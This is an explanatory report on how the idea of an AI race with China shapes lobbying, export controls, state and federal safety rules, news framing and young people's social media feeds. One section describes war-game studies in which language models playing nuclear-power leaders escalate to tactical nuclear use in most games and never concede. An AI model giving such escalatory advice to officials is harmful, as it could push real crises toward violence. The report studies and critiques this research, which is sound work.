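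OpenAI asked for the widest range of things. In March 2025 it sent the government comments on the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was preparing. OpenAI (2025) described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and connected all five of its main proposals to competition with China:

- Companies that joined a voluntary federal testing programme should get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 such bills already proposed that year, and its example of a law to override was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed six months before.
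- The government should promote American AI in as much of the world as possible, keep it from China, and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips.
- American companies should remain free to train AI on copyrighted material.
- The country should build more data centres and power supply.
- Government agencies should adopt AI as quickly as private companies do.

OpenAI also appealed to young people's interests. It wrote that AI creates prosperity and freedom worth fighting for, "especially for younger generations", and that about a third of ChatGPT's American users were aged 18 to 24.

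Some of these requests have more to do with China than others. If Chinese companies train on copyrighted books whatever the law says, a strict American rule burdens only the companies that obey it. OpenAI's complaint about state laws is similar, since California can enforce a law more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou. Both arguments may be wrong, but they do depend on Chinese competition. The case for putting AI into ordinary government offices would be about as strong if China had no AI companies.

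Other companies used similar language but wanted somewhat different things. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted the government to build its own ability to test powerful AI systems. Companies have since taken the message to voters through campaign groups and social media advertising.

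### One story, opposite policies

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended tighter controls on that equipment the year before. WIRED, as cited by Transformer, traced the key work on the restrictions to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission.

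The 2022 chip controls are probably the best evidence that the race story changed a policy, because some of the people who made the argument went on to shape the rules. But fear of losing a race to AGI can explain only part of the decision. The administration acted a month before ChatGPT was released, and the idea that AGI was imminent spread in Washington mostly afterwards. Officials at the time justified the controls mainly by pointing to the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, a worry that doesn't depend on any theory about AGI.

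On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies". But R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, since the Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform.

Trump's officials kept the story of a race with China but drew a different conclusion about chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided". The AI Now Institute observes that the arms race had become a "double-edged sword" for companies like Nvidia and Oracle, because it helped to justify restrictions that closed a huge market to them. Phenomenal World (2025) adds that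 Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 only partly reversed Biden's policy. Its export programme offers America's allies complete packages of hardware, models, software and standards, according to the law firm Katten. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported that the plan also calls for wider export controls against adversaries. These two policies are consistent, but the 2022 controls are harder to reconcile with the later decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China.

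The two policies reflect different beliefs about AI. Someone who expects AGI soon, and thinks that whoever gets it first will dominate, has good reason to keep chips from China. Someone who thinks AGI is far off may care more about whose products the world buys. Both views are compatible with "beating China", so an official can't use the phrase to choose between the policies, although it helps win support for either one.

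### How a race could weaken safety rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* sums up the attitude as "win first, tidy up later". The belief assumes that a lead gained by going faster will last, that safety rules slow companies down substantially, and that the lead adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away. If any of these assumptions is false, giving up oversight is a bad trade.

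Abiri thinks they all are. Against the first, he cites the gap between American and Chinese AI systems, which shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies, partly by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental law, which has generally done little harm to competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because a three-month delay matters more to a company that releases a new model every few months than to a carmaker. His first point also won't persuade anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that even a short lead could be decisive.

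He finds a similar pattern in Beijing. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from its draft rules on generative AI. But it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". A government that believes it is in a race can still regulate strictly when it cares enough about what the rules protect.

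A less visible change is in how much danger people will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines a risk threshold as the level of risk above which someone must act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of routine living, and a design target far below it. Engineers also limit how often a safety system may fail. The four standard levels range from at most one failure in every 10 times the system is needed, at the loosest, to at most one in 10,000, at the strictest.

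No government or international body has set an agreed threshold of this kind for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of an arms race has helped AI companies set their own. Waiting for proof of safety looks reckless if falling behind China is the greatest danger. Developers choose their own tests, which are often general, such as whether a model can solve puzzles or resist attempts to provoke harmful answers. An aviation regulator, by contrast, checks a particular design against requirements for its intended use.

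AI companies also borrow the term "safety case" from engineering, where it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose in a specific setting. The companies use the term more loosely, so a military buyer may approve a system that nobody has shown to be safe for the job.

Their historical comparison is a good one. Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project, and he drew up his methods during a real nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. That rivalry did not stop American engineers from setting strict limits.

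Khlaaf and Myers West have less evidence that race talk caused the looser standards. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence. Its work led to a new unit for rapid experimentation, even though the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities". Race talk could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that nobody yet knows how to calculate a failure rate for software that people can ask to do almost anything. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat many of the dangers AI companies test for as speculative. That view became harder to defend in 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure.

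### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, paid for a website called stopsb1047.com. According to Transformer, the site asked Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The assembly passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

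Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but he gave different reasons. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also had a large local industry to protect, regardless of China. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones, but a year later he signed SB 53, another law on the largest AI developers. Chinese models had come closer to American ones by then, so if fear of China had decided the veto, he should have been even less willing to sign.

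SB 1047 therefore clearly shows companies arguing for a Regulation Sacrifice, but it is weak evidence that the argument decided the outcome. Khlaaf and Myers West's account describes the veto's result better than its cause. After the veto, AI companies in California went on deciding for themselves how safe their models needed to be.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The race story's influence is easier to see in the AI Action Plan, which the administration opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to stay ahead. It tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to take a state's AI laws into account when awarding AI funding. It also orders a review of the Federal Trade Commission investigations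 that began under Biden. The plan's call for a "try-first" culture in American industry sounds much like the lower safety threshold that Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

Much of this would probably have happened without China. The instruction to repeal rules cites a January 2025 order on deregulation in general. Two of Trump's AI officials came from companies with an interest in the result. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The race story, a general dislike of regulation and the influence of donors all pushed policy in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

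Some passages in the plan don't fit a pure Regulation Sacrifice. The plan admits that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It treats national security here as a reason for more care, and calls for research into understanding and controlling AI systems and for better ways of testing them. It also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

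Supporters of the race story did badly when they needed votes in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the AI arms race. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The administration then tried other ways to limit state regulation. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026 members of both parties were discussing a draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

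### The order that Trump postponed

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May 2026. The order would have set up a voluntary system in which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 90 days before sharing them more widely. Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some of the executives were already in the air, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026).

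Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that voluntary testing could become a licensing system, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced AI, had also spoken to Trump. This is the most direct evidence in any of the three cases, because Trump made the decision himself and named China as his reason the same day.

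Reporters heard several other explanations. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some people said several chief executives could not attend. Government departments were also fighting over who would test the models, and some in the industry wondered why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws. More than one of these explanations may be true. If Trump already disliked the order, the warning about China may have mattered mainly because it gave him a reason he could state publicly.

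On 2 June Trump signed an order almost identical to the one he had postponed. Lennett (2026) compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Both versions expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. So even if the China argument caused both the delay and the shorter review, it held up the order by twelve days and took 60 days off a voluntary process. The shorter period also has a practical explanation. One policy expert pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and the government's testers might not have been able to keep up.

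The signed order partly addresses the complaint that AI companies set their own limits. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". But the tests are classified, so the public can't debate them. The threshold also only identifies models the government would like to examine, and doesn't set a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back.

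While officials were still negotiating over the order, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies because of national security concerns, according to press reports cited by Kahn. In this case, a security argument led to tighter control over an American company, the opposite of what the Regulation Sacrifice predicts.

### Laws that passed anyway

Three large states have passed laws on advanced AI despite the warnings about China. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state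 law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The governors signed all three after the Action Plan threatened the funding of states with burdensome AI laws. Opponents of regulation may still have won something, since SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to test. But Illinois went further than California, so the states have not been steadily retreating. The race story may matter less to governors and state legislators, who don't run foreign policy and hear more from voters worried about jobs and children.

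Britain's government has also responded to competition by proposing common rules. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, an idea the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

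The compact is still only a proposal, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. Abiri criticises a similar reluctance in the United States, where politicians hesitate to impose strict rules unless rivals accept comparable ones. But Britain has another reason to put international rules first, since most of the leading AI companies are based abroad and a British law would have limited effect on them.

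### If the security concern is right

People who take the race seriously can accept most of this history and still think the lobbyists were right. Transformer itself grants that some of the lobbyists are true believers with legitimate concerns. The historian Hal Brands argues that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", a line Alnajar quotes in a review of a book Brands edited. On this view, anything that shrinks the American lead makes the world more dangerous. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise says the United States needs to win the race to remain the leading military and economic power and to uphold global security.

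The American lead is now only about six months, which gives them some support, because a rule that once seemed a small burden could now do more harm. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the postponed order but accept that someone could sincerely oppose it. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and the extra security might be small compared with the growing harm of slowing American development.

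A sincere fear of China doesn't determine a person's view of regulation, though. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI would soon pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security, and that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Three years later his company supported the voluntary testing system. Ferguson (2026) is alarmed that the AI race between two superpowers is "barely controlled". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and one of the best-known China hawks on the American right, joined more than 60 other Trump supporters in asking the president to test and approve powerful models before their release.

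Someone who wants to drop a particular safety rule because they fear China has to show that the rule would shorten the American lead by a meaningful amount, and that the lost time matters more than what testers would find. That may be true of a slow licensing system for every new chatbot. It is much less plausible for thirty days of testing on a model like Mythos, because Chinese hackers could also exploit any flaws left undiscovered.

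## How do news media present AI as a matter of war?

In 2017 and 2018 Wired, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal ran headlines about a new arms race in AI. In *Mainframes*, their first study of how typical this language was, researchers at CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They counted every description of AI development as a race between governments or companies, which they called the competition frame.

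They also recorded what each writer used the frame for. Most used it to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to call for change or criticised the frame itself, especially in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news. In the United States, the people most often linked to calls for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

AI coverage as a whole was growing so fast that the number of race articles rose over the period, even though their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Raw numbers alone can therefore mislead. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results, up from fewer than 300 before 2016.

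In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. This time they compared the race frame with three others: killer robots (autonomous weapons), a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
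|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The race frame was the most common of the four, but only 2.6 percent of the articles that mentioned AI used any of them. Much of the rest was ordinary financial reporting.

The true share of race stories could be higher, because an article counted only if a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters, or three or four words, of a mention of AI. But many of the articles counted had little to do with war. The frame included rivalry between companies, and race articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. About 30 percent of the occurrences came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases. The New York Times used the killer-robot frame more often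 than the race frame, by 121 to 105.

The killer robot frame peaked in 2015, when it was almost as common as the race frame, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Imbrie and colleagues connect the peak with the publicity work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the open letter on autonomous weapons appeared the same year. They also suggest that tougher talk in foreign policy journals between 2012 and 2015 later spread to general news. That is possible, but both kinds of outlet may have been reporting the same events.

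### Newer counts, and how Chinese news differs

The CSET studies end before ChatGPT's release. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) partly fills this gap with articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, plus 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison. They had two language models state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords.

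North American articles more often had morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, while articles from the other regions put more emphasis on progress, cooperation and competitiveness. These differences don't suggest that North American newsrooms were unusually preoccupied with winning a race, though a story's moral can differ from its frame. An article about a chip war could easily end in a lesson about risk. Piper and Pearman did not count race or war language, so their study can't update CSET's figures.

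The researchers estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41 percent. North American stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, though this gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the general tone. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from North American news being more negative in general.

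The keywords from the two models often differed, although human readers judged most of them relevant. The Chinese articles were in English, which is not what most people in China read.

Counting words also can't distinguish people who believe the race story from people who report on it. In 2026 Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* described China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments about slowing AI down. Experts told Semafor it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving opposition to data centres. A search for "AI race" would find this article along with the ones it criticises.

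### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

In January 2025, Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment" in a social media post, and the phrase became the best-known description of the model. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against California's SB 1047. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, much of the media coverage also treated the release mainly as a story about geopolitics.

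The phrase "Sputnik moment" had been used about AI before. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, in 2017, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and others called the win China's Sputnik moment. In that case, China was the country reacting to an American company's advance.

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, an American model. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* put R1's cost at a small fraction of OpenAI's, and DeepSeek's developers said they had relied more heavily on less advanced chips. The model was also open-source, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* points out. American technology shares fell sharply the following Monday because investors feared that the American AI industry was overvalued. Prices partly recovered later that week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article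 *DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was catching up with the United States, but the comparison to Sputnik suggests that China had pulled ahead. In 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, before the United States had launched one. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* recalls that Americans panicked because they saw a gap between Soviet space technology and their own. The rocket was also a type of missile built to carry a nuclear warhead to America. R1 was a language model that Americans could use for free, and it matched something an American company had already done. It was a surprise, as Sputnik was, and it raised fair questions about whether export controls were working.

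Some writers rejected the Sputnik comparison but still described AI as a race. CSIS said R1 was not a Sputnik moment, then warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be one. Three other Chinese labs had announced strong models at about the same time, and CSIS thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the announcements. The timing is weak evidence of that, since companies have their own reasons to announce products before the Lunar New Year holiday.

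Chinese state media answered in a lighter tone. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, a China Daily opinion piece, Zhou (2025) put the question to DeepSeek's own model and reported its reply that China had risen from a "follower" to a "parallel runner". This still describes a race, but a closer one. Overall, Chinese and Western news about DeepSeek was mostly neutral, though Chinese outlets were more often positive and Western ones more often negative.

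### Nuclear war games between language models

A year later, news stories reported that AI systems seemed eager to start a nuclear war. The stories were based on an experiment by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

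On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that would move it one to three steps up the scale.

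In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of battlefield nuclear weapons. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. In 76 percent of the games, a side threatened a strategic strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even a symbolic one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that followed GPT-5.2's choice of extreme actions short of all-out war.

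GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually after showing restraint. When the games had a deadline, it won six out of eight and reached the tactical nuclear level every time.

Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) misstates the figure in its headline. The 95 percent is the share of games in which AI used nuclear weapons at least once, not the share of choices. The counts in the underlying paper imply that at most about one choice in nine was at the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

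Other reports differed from the paper in smaller ways. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models were willing to use nuclear weapons "without reservations" in several scenarios, although GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical strikes in about 75 percent of games, but that is roughly the share of players who reached that level, counting the two sides of each game separately. It also reported that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out nuclear war, although Gemini had.

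Some of the confusion came from King's College London as well as from journalists. The university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for nuclear signalling in its headline, but quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use. The paper contains both figures, because both sides also made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games. Payne's category of tactical use includes two steps on the ladder that are only threats to strike cities. He notes three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike.

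Axios also reported that opponents backed down 25 percent of the time after a nuclear attack, which matches Payne's summary for King's College London. In the paper, however, the 25 percent covers all nuclear-level moves, including warnings. After the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the figure was 18 percent in one passage and 14 percent in another.

None of these reports explained that the rules favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also gave the models frightening instructions, telling them in one scenario that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A nuclear strike under these conditions doesn't show that a model "likes" nuclear weapons.

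A related objection is that Payne's Cold War setting steered the models. He replies that they behaved very differently under identical conditions. This is a fair point, and the rules don't explain why no model made even a symbolic concession. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), which covers an earlier simulation with a different design, reports that all five models tested escalated in some form and that some cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

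### What a simulation can say about real governments

War games normally have human players because their purpose is to study how people decide under pressure. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that a game without people provides evidence about language models but very little about how leaders would behave. They also plausibly attribute the escalation to the texts used to train the models. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts rarely appear in the training texts.

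Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Anyone who used the models to predict how the US or China would act would therefore probably expect too much violence.

The simulations are more relevant to governments that ask AI for advice. Axios quoted Payne as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that armed forces already use such systems to support decisions. The American military used Claude during its raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests that a model that seems cautious in one test may give reckless advice when an official describes the same crisis as a last chance to act. Testers should therefore vary the wording and the time limits.

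The experiment can't show how often this would happen, or whether an official would take the advice. Payne says 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

More stories of this kind are likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes the King's study as one of scores of similar projects, whose funders include the US Department of Defense, Anthropic and several foundations.

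### Older images of China

Kerry McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race draws on old racial images of China. "Yellow Peril" is a racist term for the fear that people from East Asia would overrun the West. In the 1980s, many Americans similarly feared Japanese technology. McInerney finds both fears in today's coverage, along with the idea of a "clash of civilisations", which the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993.

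She gathered her examples in 2022 and 2023 from daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and picked out articles that seemed relevant. This is a reasonable way to study how an idea works, but it can't show how common the idea is.

Some of her quotations strongly support her argument. In 2019 the journalist Craig Smith traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". He was explaining a government's power by the supposed character of its people. In 2023 Richard Moore, an American Air Force general, contrasted a "Judeo-Christian society" that has "a moral compass" with societies built on different foundations. This is civilisational language, but it came from an officer, not a reporter.

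Other examples are weaker. McInerney warns that biological metaphors in writing about the race risk reviving racist ideas about competing races, and she includes Paul Scharre's comparison with predators and prey. But Scharre's point about automation would apply equally to France and Britain. She also cites the 2021 warning about China from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but that was about a state's plans, and she accepts that criticism of the Chinese Communist Party can be legitimate.

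Racial fear is hard to separate from fear of a powerful rival. Americans also feared the Soviet Union, and the phrase "Sputnik moment" comes from that rivalry. When Senator Tom Cotton proposed in 2021 to bar Chinese graduate students from science courses, he compared them to Soviet scientists. McInerney's best evidence that rivalry doesn't fully explain the fear is Japan, a democracy and an American ally when Americans panicked about its industry. In 1982 two Detroit car workers, angry about Japanese competition, beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death.

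People are still at risk of being treated as extensions of a state. In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage, and MIT Technology Review later found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. As far as McInerney's evidence shows, AI coverage did not cause that programme. But a journalist who writes "the Chinese" when the subject is a ministry in Beijing or a company in Hangzhou makes it easier to treat people of Chinese heritage as extensions of the Chinese state.

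## What do young people see about AI and war in their feeds?

Most AI videos that people watch on YouTube and TikTok are not about war. The best evidence is Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, a study of about 25,000 videos posted in 2026 that together had more than two billion views. Neither war nor China is among the twelve themes in its results.

The researchers searched both platforms for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos with speech-recognition software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then filtered the videos by relevance and attitude to AI, checked the remaining ones more strictly, and gave each a topic from a fixed list. The researchers set the cut-off points using samples they had checked by hand. They found about three videos that embraced AI for every one that opposed it. They weighted each topic by views, so widely watched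 videos counted for more.

| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos opposing AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |
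| Not listed | 4% | Not listed | 19% |

Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, is the most catastrophic of these themes. It makes up 8 percent of the opposing side, or about 2 percent of the whole if the three-to-one ratio also holds for views. Many of the most popular videos on it were clips of well-known people, such as AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of their views. One TikTok about Anthropic's Mythos model included Ultron, the killer robot from the Marvel films.

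Some of the videos that the study doesn't list could still be about war. On the same assumption, those videos account for about 8 percent of views, so war would be a small subject even if every one of them were about it. These figures give little support to the claim that talk of an AI war floods young people's feeds.

The study may have missed some war videos, though. A neutral explainer about chip controls would probably have failed the filter because it takes no side on AI. A video about killer robots might have been labeled existential risk, since the models had to pick from a fixed list of categories. The categories also don't separate sponsored posts and advocacy films from the rest. The researchers didn't know how old the viewers were.

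Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, sorted 11,083 posts about AI from r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, into eight themes, none of which is about war. The most common themes were everyday and social use (36.8 percent), creativity (14.1 percent), and schoolwork (12 percent). Even in posts about the future, the typical words were about jobs, people being replaced, and the water that AI uses.

Zhu's themes came from a sample of 600 posts written between 2023 and 2025, so a subject that took off in 2026 could not have had its own theme. Nobody can check the posters' ages. AI of any kind came up in only about 1 percent of all posts on the forum in the first seven months of 2026, although that was more than double its share in the previous three years.

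### World War III, mostly without AI

Young people do see a lot of posts about war, but these are separate from posts about AI. In January 2020 an American drone strike in Iraq killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, and "World War III" was soon trending on Twitter. Jamie Withorne, then a research assistant at a nuclear non-proliferation research centre, came across about 300 jokes about it within 48 hours. She sorted them into seven themes in *The Memeification of International Security*, published in Inkstick.

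Jokes about the draft, or compulsory military service, were by far the most common, especially on TikTok. Others were about films and video games, the two earlier world wars, troubles of being young such as debt and dating, or what a war would mean for black, gay or Mexican Americans. Many were about tanks, which posters hoped would have a socket for playing music from their phones. People also joked about how many jokes there were.

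AI was not among the themes, although a drone had set off the episode. Posts also rarely mentioned the weapons that make a third world war so frightening, with only two mentioning missiles and three mentioning nuclear war.

Withorne concluded that the next generation was uninterested in international conflict and didn't understand it. But 300 jokes are too little evidence for that conclusion, and she acknowledged that her own social media habits had affected which posts she saw.

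The jokes returned in June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran. Know Your Meme's *WW3 Draft Memes / World War 3 Military Draft* documents several of them. On 19 June, before the United States had joined the war, an X user remembered that the draft covered ages 18 to 25 and joked about turning 26 in ten days. The post had 1.6 million views within four days. After American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, a TikTok sketch about Gen Z being drafted got about 931,000 plays in a day. YPulse's *Gen Z is coping with the possibility of World War III* (2025) mentions "get ready with me" videos tagged #ww3 and a parody ballad asking Iran not to bomb "us".

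A third wave of jokes about World War III followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, which killed the country's supreme leader. *Iran, US and Israel conflict leads to meme fest on internet*, in The Express Tribune, quotes an X user who complained on 2 March that the war had started before she'd had an angry love confession in the rain. ClearanceJobs, a site for people who work in American defence, traces the template for these jokes back to 2020. This time officials gave people some reason to wonder about the draft. According to WBUR (2026), the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Trump had not ruled it out. But officials had announced no plan to bring it back, and doing so would require Congress to act, as the student newspaper The Nicholls Worth explained.

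None of the examples in these accounts is about AI or a race with China. The writers picked posts that struck them and didn't count mentions of AI, so they may have missed a few. Still, the "WW3" posts that teenagers saw on TikTok in those weeks were mostly jokes about Iran and the draft, so they are poor evidence that young people hear a great deal about an AI war.

### How a draft joke spreads

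A draft joke turns distant news into a personal question. Most teenagers can't say much about Iran's nuclear programme, but anyone can wonder whether they would have to fight. The joke from 19 June, for example, used only a birthday and an age limit.

Next, someone turns the joke into a format that others can copy. *War Memes Are Turning Conflict Into Content*, an article from the spring of 2026, says the memes that spread fastest have usually lost their context and are easy to recognise and remix. That spring, users lip-synced to a rap song called "Bazooka", and making a new version took little more than a new face or caption. The same format can be reused for the next crisis, which is partly why the posts of 2020, 2025 and 2026 look so alike.

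Recommendation software then brings the joke to people who never searched for it. TikTok chooses the videos on each user's For You page based on what that person has watched and liked. Someone who watches one sketch about the draft to the end will probably get another. Creators notice which sketches do well and make their own versions.

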